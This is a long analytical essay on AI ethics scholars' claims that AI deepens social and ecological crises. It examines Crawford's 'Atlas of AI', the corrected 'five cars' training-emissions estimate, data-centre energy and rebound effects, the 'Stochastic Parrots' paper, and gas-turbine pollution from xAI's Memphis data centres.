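# How AI ethics scholars see AI as entrenching existing social and ecological crises

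## The argument, and its broadest statement in Crawford's "Atlas of AI"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people associate with thinking, such as recognising a face, ranking job applicants or writing text. Nearly all current systems learn from data during training, when developers feed a model huge numbers of examples and adjust it until its outputs are good enough. During inference, the finished model answers requests. Both stages need specialised chips and electricity, and training also needs data that people have gathered and often labelled by hand.

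Researchers who study the harm AI does as companies and governments build and use it today are often called AI ethics scholars. They include Kate Crawford, of the University of Southern California and Microsoft Research, the linguist Emily Bender, and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Emma Strubell. They broadly agree that AI's main danger lies in worsening problems the world already has: inequality, the extraction of resources and labour, and climate change. Other researchers worry most about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. Several AI ethics scholars argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the existing problems.

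AI might worsen existing social and ecological crises in three ways. It consumes resources, from metals to water. It distributes harms and benefits unequally, so that a miner or a data labeller is harmed by work that a distant company profits from. And it concentrates power, because few companies and governments can afford to build it. Each of these can occur without the others. A technology might use a great deal of electricity and benefit everyone about equally, or use hardly any and still give an employer detailed control over staff. So each needs its own evidence, including who bears the harm and how much of it would not have happened without AI, which is the problem of attribution.

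### AI as a "registry of power"

Crawford (2021) makes the broadest version of the case in *Atlas of AI*. She links the harms through the idea of extraction, which means taking minerals, labour and data from people and places that get little of the return.

Crawford begins with Clever Hans, a German stallion who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof around 1900, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out that he was reading tiny changes in his questioners' posture and breathing. Crawford is interested in how many people helped make the horse intelligent. His trainer, the newspapers, the crowds who came to watch and an official commission all had some stake in whether he was. She thinks AI works the same way, and that a description of its algorithms leaves most of it out.

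This is why Crawford calls AI "neither artificial nor intelligent". It needs mines, fuel and a great deal of human work, and it can't discern anything until people have trained it or written rules for it. She therefore uses "AI" to mean a "massive industrial formation that includes politics, labor, culture, and capital", and "machine learning" to mean the techniques.

Building AI at scale takes so much capital that only the rich can do it, and the systems represent the world in ways that suit whoever paid for them. AI therefore ends up serving "existing dominant interests", which is what Crawford means by calling it a "registry of power", a record of who already had money and authority.

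### Earth: Clayton Valley and San Francisco

In the first chapter, Earth, Crawford drives from San Francisco to Silver Peak, a town of about 125 people in Nevada's Clayton Valley that had the only operating lithium mine in the United States when she wrote. The mine's owner pumps brine from under a dry lake bed into open ponds, where the water evaporates. Lithium is used in the rechargeable batteries that power phones and laptops and provide backup power for the data centres where AI runs. MIT Technology Review (2021) called the trip a "forceful illustration" of how close the mine is to Silicon Valley.

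Crawford compares today's technology companies to the gold merchants of nineteenth-century San Francisco. Following the geographer Gray Brechin, she describes a city that grew rich on gold and silver from California and Nevada. The miners stripped forests and fouled rivers far from town, so the people who made the money could forget where it came from. She argues that mining has always been profitable because nobody counts the sick miners, dirty water and displaced communities as costs.

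The comparison is good, but Silver Peak is an odd example to support it, because Crawford documents little injury there. She describes pipes, green ponds and a deposit that will run out in forty years by the most optimistic estimate. The poisoned ground in her account of the valley is at Blair, a nearby ghost town where a gold company ran a cyanide mill before the First World War.

Her stronger evidence comes from Asia. Near Baotou in Inner Mongolia, an artificial lake holds more than 180 million tons of waste powder from ore processing. Rare earths are metals used in speakers, hard drives and motors, and the Chinese Society of Rare Earths estimates that refining one ton of them leaves 75,000 litres of acidic water and a ton of radioactive residue. On the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, unregistered miners dive from makeshift pontoons to suck tin ore off the seabed. Middlemen mix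 this ore with ore from authorised mines, and the tin passes through solder makers to the suppliers of Apple, Tesla and Amazon. After a few such steps, buyers find it very hard to know what they have bought. Intel, which has more than 16,000 suppliers, spent over four years gaining a basic understanding of its own supply chain.

Crawford also tells the story of gutta-percha, a latex that Victorian engineers used to insulate undersea telegraph cables. Loggers felled the Southeast Asian tree that produces it almost to extinction. She writes that one ton of the latex took around 900,000 trees, but this must be wrong, because at her own figure of eleven ounces a tree, a ton would take roughly 3,000. The 900,000 figure is closer to what the entire 250-ton Atlantic cable would have needed. The error doesn't change the fact that the tree nearly died out, but it is a reason to check the book's numbers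 before repeating them, even though Virginia Dignum calls the book "meticulously researched" in a *Nature* review that Crawford quotes on her website.

### Labor: the warehouse and the hidden worker

In the chapter on labour, Crawford asks what happens to people when software sets the pace of their work, rather than the familiar question of whether robots will replace them.

Shifts at Amazon's warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, last ten hours. Workers get an unpaid half-hour meal break and are allowed another fifteen minutes off task, and they scan themselves in and out of the break rooms. Robots bring them shelves weighing up to 3,000 pounds, and the workers pick out the oddly shaped items that robots can't handle. Many of the workers Crawford saw wore knee braces, wrist guards or elbow bandages. When she remarked on it, her guide pointed to the vending machines that stock painkillers.

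"The rate", the number of items a worker must get through in the allotted time, drives all this. Abdi Muse, who runs a community organisation for East African workers in Minneapolis, told Crawford that Amazon fired people whose rate dropped three times, however long they had worked there, and that workers skipped bathroom breaks to keep up. When workers organised, Amazon's representatives in Minnesota would discuss many things but never the rate. Muse recalled them saying "the rate is our business model". Executives and engineers in Seattle had set the rate and tuned the distribution software to it, so the local managers could not change it.

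The evidence here is one author's observation and one organiser's testimony. Crawford gives no injury statistics for the warehouse and does not compare it with warehouses that lack such software. But the episode shows rather well how a decision that a local supervisor might once have been flexible about can move into a computer system a thousand miles away.

The other workers she describes are harder to see. AI developers need people to label images, check outputs and screen out violent material, and they often hire them by the task through online platforms. The best known is Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon built after its own software failed to spot duplicate product pages, and named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" with a man hidden inside. The start-up x.ai also relied on hidden workers. It sold a scheduling assistant called "Amy" as AI, but contract workers sometimes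 spent fourteen hours a day correcting Amy's emails.

Crawford cites an International Labour Organization survey of 3,500 platform workers in 75 countries. A substantial number earned less than their local minimum wage, although most were highly educated. She explains that paying them properly would make AI more expensive. She notes that researchers used to pay students for the same work, but the platforms were much quicker and cheaper.

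All of this predates 2021 and describes the platforms before chatbots became widely used. Those chatbots run on language models, which learn to predict text and can then generate it. Developers now also hire people to write and rate the chatbots' answers. The survey is decent evidence that this industry relied on low-paid labour as it grew, but it doesn't show what the newer workers earn.

### How the chapters become one argument

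The other four chapters move from the extraction of materials and labor to the extraction of information. In "Data", Crawford describes how developers harvest whatever is publicly accessible online, including selfies and old newsgroup conversations, and come to treat it as infrastructure that belongs to nobody. In "Classification", she compares the labels they then attach to the work of Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century craniologist who measured skulls to rank races. She argues that the power lies in deciding which differences count, so fixing biased data would leave the main problem in place.

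The chapter "Affect" covers software marketed as able to read emotions from faces. The idea goes back to psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that everyone shows a small set of emotions through the same facial expressions. Scientists dispute the theory, but companies still sell the software to employers, schools and police.

The chapter "State" draws on the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2013. One program, TREASUREMAP, was designed to map every device on the internet in near real time. Crawford argues that military money shaped the field from the 1950s on, and that intelligence tools have since spread to police stations and unemployment offices. To show how tangled the trade has become, she cites Belgrade, where the police director ordered two thousand cameras and the Serbian government signed with the Chinese company Huawei to run the system.

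Crawford's "Atlas of AI" links lithium ponds to police cameras through two practices that she finds in every chapter, extraction and abstraction. A company or a state takes something from people who are in no position to refuse, then presents the result as pure computation, which hides the taking. She argues that the proceeds go to those who were already powerful, which makes it easier for them to take more. At the top she puts the "Great Houses of AI", the half-dozen or so companies that dominate large-scale computing.

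Her premise about capital has held up. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and will pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continues. That supports the claim that few can build such models. Whether the models serve only the few is a separate question, since a product can enrich its maker and still be useful to many other people, and Crawford doesn't try to count the uses. Schön and colleagues conclude that the environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities while the benefits go to a few well-resourced actors. But their paper is a narrative literature review illustrated with six interviews, and it doesn't measure the harm or the benefits.

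Reviewers have mostly liked the book's sweep. The *Financial Times* called it "a valuable corrective to much of the hype", one of many admiring lines that Crawford reprints. Turning Point's *Mapping the Planetary Costs of AI*, a largely favourable review from 2024, criticises the book from the left. It finds a colonial logic in every chapter and faults Crawford for seeming reluctant to say so. The more serious difficulty is whether she can support the claims she already makes, which I think is the first question a reader will have after reading about Clayton Valley.

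### How much of this is AI?

The argument is easiest to test on lithium, because Crawford gives the figures. A smartphone battery contains about three-tenths of an ounce, while a Tesla Model S battery contains about 138 pounds, as much as some 7,400 phones. By an estimate she cites, Tesla alone used half of all the lithium hydroxide consumed in the world. Cobalt goes into the same batteries, and two of the rare earths she lists are used in electric car motors as well as iPhone speakers. Car makers would still want the lithium under Clayton Valley if every AI company closed.

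It is unclear what share of each mineral ends up in AI hardware. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, name cobalt, lithium, gallium, copper, tungsten and germanium among the metals that AI hardware and infrastructure require. They also report that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, gives no detailed data on its suppliers or internal processes, which in their view makes a full accounting impossible. Knowing which metals are used isn't enough to work out the quantities, so the share could be small for lithium and much larger for gallium, and no one outside the industry would be able to show it.

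In the same paper, Luccioni and colleagues write that 54% of "technology-critical materials" come from Indigenous or peasant territory and that 62% come from drought-prone zones. These figures seem to support the argument, but their source, *Energy transition minerals and their intersection with land-connected peoples* by Owen, Kemp and colleagues, studies something else. It maps 5,097 mining projects for the minerals that wind, solar and battery technology require, including iron and copper. It found that 54% of the projects were on or near Indigenous peoples' land, 33% were on or near peasant land, and 69% were on or near at least one of the two. The 62% is the share of the projects in that 69% that face high water risk.

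The figure for "Indigenous or peasant" should therefore have been 69%, so the error understated it. More important, these are percentages of projects, not of material, and "near" means within about ten kilometres. Some 3,556 of the projects were at an early stage, so much of the sample had yet to produce anything. None of the data isolates AI. The study does establish who lives near the mines, and 85% of known lithium reserves and resources are on or near Indigenous land. But the demand behind its projections comes from the effort to stop burning fossil fuels, which Owen and colleagues quote the International Energy Agency as forecasting will increase lithium demand more than fortyfold by 2040. The harm from lithium mining that AI is accused of deepening is therefore mostly a side effect of the attempt to solve the climate crisis.

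Even if AI accounts for only a small share of demand, it may still bear some responsibility for extraction, because it can change how much other industries extract. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, separate the harm AI does as a physical object from the harm done with it, and they point to companies that use it to find oil, gas and ore more cheaply. Luccioni and colleagues cite a group of Microsoft employees, who estimated that a single deal to help Exxon Mobil raise its output by 50,000 barrels a day could add several times as much carbon as Microsoft planned to remove that year. If the estimate is roughly right, this extraction is easier to attribute to AI than lithium mining is, since the extra barrels are by definition the ones that would have stayed in the ground without the software. However, the employees opposed the deal, and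 they were estimating its possible effect.

How much of the harm to workers can be attributed to AI depends on the kind of work. Crawford describes factory owners timing workers with stopwatches more than a century ago, and she calls workplace AI a return to those practices. She also says that some of today's tracking relies on machine learning and some on much simpler programs. Only the pressure that a supervisor with a stopwatch could not have applied can be attributed to AI, and she gives no way to measure it. Data work, such as labelling training images, exists because of AI, and so do its conditions. Whether it leaves workers worse off depends on what else they could have earned, which a comparison with the minimum wage doesn't show.

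Crawford would probably answer that this criticism misunderstands the purpose of an atlas. She calls the book a "partial account", and Parsons, in *Mining More Than Data*, reports her remark that "we need many atlases". Her subject is an industrial system, and she did not set out to measure each customer's share of a mine's output. If AI means the whole formation of batteries, cables, warehouses and capital, then the phone in the van and the car on the road are part of her subject, and the fact that they use more lithium than a server does is no objection.

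That is a fair defence of the book as description, but so wide a definition makes its causal claims less specific to AI. "AI causes this harm" comes close to "the modern electronics industry causes this harm", which was already true before anyone trained a language model. Crawford can use the definition to show that AI depends on a damaging system, but not to show how much less damage there would be with less AI, or that this damage outweighs AI's other dangers, since both of those claims depend on amounts. The definition also groups together harms that call for different responses. A person trying to protect Clayton Valley would do better to start with mining permits and battery recycling than with limits on AI, whereas someone worried about the pay of data labellers can go straight to the companies that train the models.

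## What training a model emits: the 2019 estimate, its correction and the totals today

Electricity use is easier to attribute to AI than lithium use is. Anyone who knows which chips trained a model, and for how long, can roughly estimate how much electricity they used and how much carbon dioxide power stations emitted to supply it. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) gave such estimates for the language models of the day, including one that became famous but was wrong. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language.

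### From watts to pounds of carbon dioxide

Strubell and colleagues trained each model for up to a day on their own graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the work, while software kept sampling the power draw. They took the full training time from the papers in which the developers had announced the models. Two multiplications did the rest:

kWh = 1.58 × hours × watts ÷ 1000

pounds of CO2e = 0.954 × kWh

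CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, combines all greenhouse gases into one figure. The watts are the combined power draw of the processors, memory and GPUs. The 1.58 covers overhead, mainly cooling, because the average data centre in 2018 used 1.58 kWh for every kWh that reached its computers. The 0.954 is the average emissions per kWh of American electricity.

The large version of the Transformer, a translation model whose design underlies today's language models, was trained on eight GPUs for 84 hours. The GPUs and their host machine drew about 1,515 watts. Strubell and colleagues estimate that the training used 201 kWh, including data-center overhead, and emitted 192 pounds of CO2e, about a tenth of their figure for one passenger flying between New York and San Francisco.

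The famous emissions estimate was for a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate designs and keeps the best. Google researchers had used one to improve the Transformer, and reported that it took 979 million training steps. The large Transformer needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps, so Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search took 274,120 hours. At the same 1,515 watts, it would have used 656,347 kWh and emitted 626,155 pounds, or 284 metric tons. An average car emits 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, fuel included, so the search had apparently emitted as much as five cars.

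A better-founded figure in the same table got much less attention. Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of a language-analysis model from their earlier work. Training it once emitted 39 pounds, but developing it took 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. Together those jobs emitted 78,468 pounds, about 36 metric tons, so counting only the final run misses nearly all of the emissions.

Strubell and colleagues asked researchers to publish their training times, to report how much a model's results depend on tuning its settings, and to favour efficient hardware and algorithms. They also wanted fairer access to computing, because companies had built most of the models they studied and academics with good ideas often couldn't afford to try them. Strubell and colleagues calculated that the hardware for their own project would cost about $145,000 to buy, roughly half the price of renting it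 on demand, and proposed a publicly funded computing centre that universities could share. Two years later, in her book, Crawford raised a similar worry about who can afford to build AI.

### Google's correction

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues calculated the search's actual emissions. The team, from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, included the people who had run the search. To save money, the program had compared candidates on a small proxy task instead of training thousands of large Transformers. It used the smaller version of the Transformer, which needed 2.3 times less computation per step, and an eighth as much data at each step. Together, these differences made the estimate 18.7 times too high even for an organisation with average equipment. Google's chips also did 3.3 times as much work per watt,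 and its data centre had an energy overhead of 1.10 instead of 1.58. The search actually emitted about 3.2 tons, 88 times less than the estimate and about as much as three passengers flying from San Francisco to New York and back.

Google had an interest in a low number, but only Google had the records, and the arithmetic is easy to follow. Patterson and colleagues also admit that the original paper scattered the necessary details across several sections, and they thank Strubell for her suggestions. They measured the GPUs in the ordinary Transformer run at 296 watts each, compared with the 189 that Strubell and colleagues had estimated, which would raise that run's energy use from 201 to 316 kWh. The 2019 method therefore somewhat underestimated the energy used in a real training run, but greatly overestimated it for a run that Strubell and colleagues had guessed at.

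The search that emitted the 3.2 tons improved a standard translation score by only 0.1, as Strubell and colleagues had pointed out. Patterson and colleagues reply that the new design reached the old accuracy with less energy, and saved 48.5 tons when Google used it to train a chatbot called Meena. A search is done once and many later models can use its result, so its emissions are a poor guide to those from training one of them.

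### What became of "five cars"

Many readers took it as that guide. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, traces the misreading to a tweet by one of the 2019 authors that showed the table. The tweet spread widely, *MIT Technology Review* and *Forbes* covered the story, and "five cars" came to mean the emissions from training any AI model, although the smallest run in the original table emitted 26 pounds. In April 2025 the claim still appeared in 9 of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use.

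A more common error appeared in about half of the same 100 articles, which said that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, or ten times as much energy as a Google search. The tenfold ratio came from a remark about cost by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with ChatGPT, and the figure for a search came from a 2009 Google blog post.

By the time Strubell helped correct the "five cars" estimate, training the largest models emitted more than that. Patterson and colleagues put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 552 tons. Google reports 1,248 tons for its Gemma models, and Meta reports 11,390 tons for Llama 3, forty times the mistaken estimate. Google's and Meta's totals each cover several models, but the largest Llama 3.1 model alone accounts for 8,930 tons.

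Models of similar size can differ widely in emissions. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) reproduces a comparison of GPT-3 with BLOOM, which is almost exactly the same size. Training BLOOM emitted 30 tons, about 18 times less than GPT-3. BLOOM used some 40% as much electricity, including overhead, but most of the difference came from its cleaner grid, which emitted 57 grams of CO2e per kWh against the 429 assumed for GPT-3.

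Even 11,390 tons is small compared with what other industries emit. A full passenger jet flying from San Francisco to New York and back emits about 180 tons, so training the whole Llama 3 family emitted about as much as 63 such trips. There were 39 million flights worldwide in 2019. If AI is making climate change noticeably worse, it must be because of how many models there are and how much people use them.

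Outsiders find this hard to check because developers publish less than they used to. In 2022, developers published a direct energy or emissions figure for 10% of notable new models. By early 2025, they published too little about most such models for anyone to estimate either. *Misinformation by Omission* also examines OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many different language models. In May 2025, 84% of its use went through models with no environmental disclosure, and 2% through models whose makers had directly published emissions or energy figures. The OpenRouter figures exclude people who use a chatbot on its own website, so they don't represent all AI use.

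Company-wide disclosure is better but patchy. According to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*, published in mid-2026, Amazon does not disclose how much electricity it uses. Only Meta reports the water used to generate its electricity, which one researcher calculated was about 24 times what its data centres used directly. No law requires companies to publish many of these figures, and there is no common standard for them. Companies can also lower their reported emissions by buying certificates for renewable power generated elsewhere. Luccioni and colleagues' paper on rebound effects cites an analysis that found the real emissions of big technology companies' data centres could exceed reported emissions by more than 600%.

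### From one model to every data centre

Training uses a minority of AI's electricity. Patterson and colleagues cite Nvidia's estimate that 80–90% of machine-learning work is inference, and Rottenberg and colleagues report that Facebook's AI computing used 70% of its power for inference, 20% for training and 10% for experiments. The argument about "five cars" was therefore about the smaller share, and the search accounted for a minority of that share.

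The best overall figures are for data centres, which run email, video streaming, online shops and other internet services as well as AI. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), put their electricity use at about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives a figure of 485 TWh for 2025, 17% higher. That is about 1.7% of world electricity. The update projected 950 TWh by 2030, about 3% of the total, and in November the agency raised this to roughly 1,000 TWh.

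Data centres' electricity use is growing at an alarming rate, but they still account for little of the overall increase in demand because other users are so much larger. World demand rose by 3% in 2025, or about 830 TWh, and data centres accounted for 70 TWh of that. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) lists industry, household appliances and commercial buildings as the main drivers.

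AI's share of the 485 TWh is uncertain. Rottenberg and colleagues explain that published estimates disagree widely because companies release little data, researchers define AI differently, and AI now runs inside so many ordinary services that it is hard to separate from other computing. Growth rates do set an upper limit, though. Data centres built mainly for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025, while the total for all data centres grew by 17%. Unless the other data centres used less electricity than the year before, the AI-focused ones can't have used more than about a third of the total in 2024 or 44% in 2025, because a larger share would have pushed overall growth above 17%. The 2025 share is at most about 0.75% of the world's electricity. This figure gives the right order of magnitude for AI, though some AI runs in ordinary data centres and some other work runs in the AI-focused ones.

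The IEA estimates that generating electricity for data centres emitted 180 million tons of CO2 in 2024, a little over half a percent of the world's total. Dividing that by the 415 TWh they used gives 0.43 kg per kWh, almost exactly the factor that Strubell and colleagues used. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the agency's November projection that data centres' electricity use will double but their emissions will rise by less, because the supply will get slightly cleaner. By 2030 the IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal to supply nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewables to supply about 70% in the European Union.

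### Does efficiency raise total use?

The IEA estimates that the energy AI needs for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Answering every conventional internet search in the world with a simple AI text reply would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

Luccioni and colleagues argue that greater efficiency may not reduce AI's total resource use, because of the rebound effect, the extra consumption that an efficiency gain causes. When the extra consumption exceeds the saving, economists call it Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that Britain burned more coal as its engines became more efficient. They point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than the year before, although each generation is more efficient. Data centres have likewise cut their overhead while using more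 electricity in total.

Google says that the energy for a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day at 3.3 watt-hours each, which is 3,300 kWh. After a 33-fold improvement, it needs 100 kWh. If the improvement then leads to ten times as many requests, the service needs 1,000 kWh, which is a rebound but still less than a third of the original use. Total use rises, as the paradox requires, only if requests grow more than 33-fold.

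Suppose requests grow to 40 million, and the service now uses 4,000 kWh. This may not be Jevons' paradox, although it looks like it. If 30 million of those requests would have come even without the efficiency gain, because the chatbot had become more useful or its maker had put it on every phone, the old technology would have needed 99,000 kWh to answer them. Efficiency would then have saved about 95,000 kWh, even though total use went up. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing why people are making more requests, which rising totals don't show. Google's emissions rose by about half between 2019 and 2024, and both that rise and Nvidia's sales fit either explanation.

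Luccioni and colleagues partly concede this, calling a net increase "highly plausible" rather than proven and writing that Jevons' paradox can oversimplify how efficiency, growth and behaviour affect one another. Studies of the whole economy also suggest that rebound rarely cancels all the savings from efficiency. Masley's *Jevons' Paradox*, a blog post that defends AI's climate record, cites a 2021 review in which the typical rebound cancelled 50–60% of the expected savings.

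Efficiency gains probably still cause some of the growth in AI use. A chip that does more work per watt usually does more work per dollar too, so efficiency can lower prices even if, as a commenter on Masley's post objects, electricity is only about 10% of the cost of AI computing. Patterson and colleagues report that power consumption and total cost of ownership were almost perfectly correlated across four generations of Google's chips. People also now ask AI for much heavier work. The IEA says that making a video or having an AI agent carry out a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. At 2023 efficiency, few customers could have paid for that. It seems fair to count some of this use as rebound, though nobody has measured how much.

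Computing has grown before without a matching rise in energy use. Patterson and colleagues cite a study in *Science* which found that between 2010 and 2018 the world's computing capacity grew by 550% while data centres' energy use grew by only 6%. Forecasters during the dot-com boom had also predicted a surge in electricity use that never came. But part of the later saving came from moving work out of inefficient server rooms into large cloud data centres, which can't be repeated. An overhead of 1.58 can fall to 1.10, as Google's did, but it can't fall below 1. The period of nearly flat energy use has ended, whatever the cause. Data centres' electricity use was already growing by 12% a year before it jumped by 17% in 2025.

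### Energy that AI saves or adds elsewhere

Masley's main argument is that rebound in data centres matters only if AI raises emissions overall. As solar panels got cheaper, factories made vastly more of them. Emissions from manufacturing soared, but this was still good for the climate because each panel prevents far more emissions than it causes. He thinks AI will probably also prevent more emissions than it causes, by running buildings, power grids and traffic more efficiently.

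Some of the numbers behind the hope that AI will help the environment are poorly supported. Companies often repeat that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10%. *Misinformation by Omission* traces the figure to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group, which based it on experience with clients and didn't publish the calculation. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that 82% reported positive effects. But most of the studies looked at a particular application, often one designed to save energy. Only 11% considered wider effects such as rebound, and just over half of those reported positive effects.

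The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use, if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them. It also estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%. These two effects roughly cancel out, and each is several times larger than the electricity that AI-focused data centres use today.

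He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, reach a gloomier result for the United States. They model AI as reducing the energy needed for each unit of output but also making it cheaper, so that people buy more. If AI saves a fraction *e* of the energy per unit, activity has to grow by *e* ÷ (1 − *e*) to cancel the saving, so a 20% saving disappears once activity grows by 25%. They find that at full adoption, commercial buildings would use the equivalent of 64 TWh less a year, while industry would use about 370 TWh more and transport about 330 TWh more. The net increase would be around 630 TWh (with a range from about 150 to 1,200), more than three times what American data centres used in 2023.

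The result depends heavily on the model's inputs. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated rebound from AI in these sectors, so they borrowed figures from other technologies. With the middle value of each range they chose for industry, AI cuts energy use per unit of output by about 17% but increases the affected activity by nearly 60%. A 20% increase would be enough to cancel the saving. American factories would need buyers for an enormous amount of extra output. A smaller rise in activity could turn the increase in energy use into a saving, so the study is better evidence that the size of the rebound matters than that AI will raise energy use overall.

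Even if AI saves energy overall, chatbots may not be worth their electricity. Another commenter on Masley's post observes that the growth in power use comes mainly from generative AI, which produces text, images and video, while most of the promised savings come from other kinds of AI. For example, Luccioni and colleagues cite Google's estimate that its navigation software cuts emissions by an average of 3.4%, a saving that doesn't require training another language model.

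## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper: who pays for large language models and who benefits

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) argues against ever larger language models. The question of who suffers from AI's emissions and who enjoys its savings is central to the paper's case, and adding up the totals doesn't settle it. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru wrote the paper with Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student in linguistics, and Margaret Mitchell, who signed it "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Models were growing fast at the time. BERT, an early Google model, had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

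Gebru left Google in December 2020 after managers told her to retract the paper. In Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation*, she says that the company fired her over an email to colleagues and that she "hadn't resigned". Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff by email that the paper had fallen short of the company's standards and that Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, so it had accepted her resignation. His email is reprinted in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

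### The double punishment

Bender and colleagues argue that the rising cost of language models "doubly punishes" marginalised communities, who gain least from the models and suffer most from climate change. They ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which is likely to be underwater by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by recent floods in Sudan to bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody is building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or for Sudanese Arabic. Gebru put it more strongly in The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), saying that the overlap between those who pay and those who benefit "is nearly zero".

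The paper is right about who suffers, since climate change harms poor communities first whatever causes it. Its case about the amount of emissions is weaker, because it relies on the mistaken "five cars" estimate and even now data centres emit only a small share of the world's carbon dioxide. AI's contribution to a flood in Sudan is tiny. It may still be unfair, but so is the contribution of holiday flights. Language models differ from other sources of emissions only if the people they harm benefit unusually little from them.

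The Dhivehi example is out of date in one respect, because Google Translate has covered the language since 2022. The paper cites an early hint of this possibility in a study of a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. The model handled some languages much better than others, but on four with little available text, it beat models trained on a similar amount of text in each language alone. Another study found that carefully designed single-language models usually did better. Still, the first result suggests that a small language can sometimes benefit from a model built mostly for big ones.

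The paper reports that over 90% of the world's languages, which together have more than a billion speakers, had little or no support from language technology. *Societal Impacts of Language Technology* (Bender, 2024) adds that even when a language is nominally supported, the software can't follow some speakers because of their dialect or stutter. Some of these people have no choice about using it, such as a job applicant whose first interview is with a virtual agent, or a caller who must get past one to reach the emergency services.

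### Who breathes the exhaust in Southaven

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so nobody can trace a flood in Sudan to one data centre, but air pollution is easier to trace. The best-documented case is that of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and runs two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

The grid couldn't supply Colossus 2 as soon as xAI wanted, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that there were 69 turbines by July 2026, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. She met Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby and whose children say the noise keeps them up at night. Logsdon's husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she doesn't think they could afford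 to move.

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, a gas that harms the lungs. They measured the gap between levels within 5 km of the turbines and levels 10 to 20 km away, then compared it with the gap on the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July 2026, the gap widened by about 49% of the earlier local average. This was the most unusual rise at any of 656 urban locations in the United States in any year since 2020. The rise grew as xAI added turbines, and it extended downwind. Two ordinary power plants nearby would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to explain it.

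About 116,000 people live in the hotspot, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. About 76% of the residents are Black and 27% live below the poverty line, compared with 52% and 18% in the surrounding Tennessee county. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor with recent data is 25 km away. The situation in the hotspot is much closer to what Bender and colleagues describe than the carbon figures are.

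Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, through fine particles that form as the exhaust drifts. Most of the modelled deaths occur away from the neighbours, who get most of the nitrogen dioxide and noise, and only half occur within about 150 km. The estimate leaves out the direct effects of nitrogen dioxide, such as childhood asthma, which would fall mainly on the neighbours.

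The estimate may also be too low. Qiang and colleagues calculated from the list of turbines and their typical emissions that the site released 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used satellite images to estimate 870 kg an hour, about 19 times what the permit for a permanent plant on the site would allow. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, that would mean about 18 a year. Gauld and colleagues had to multiply their raw satellite estimate by 1.78, because the same method underestimated emissions at seven power plants where they were known. The amount of gas delivered by pipeline supports the lower figure, since burning it would produce 181 to 309 kg an hour at the rates found in tests of similar turbines. The higher figure can be right only if the turbines without modern exhaust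 controls emit at least twice as much per unit of electricity as Qiang and colleagues assumed.

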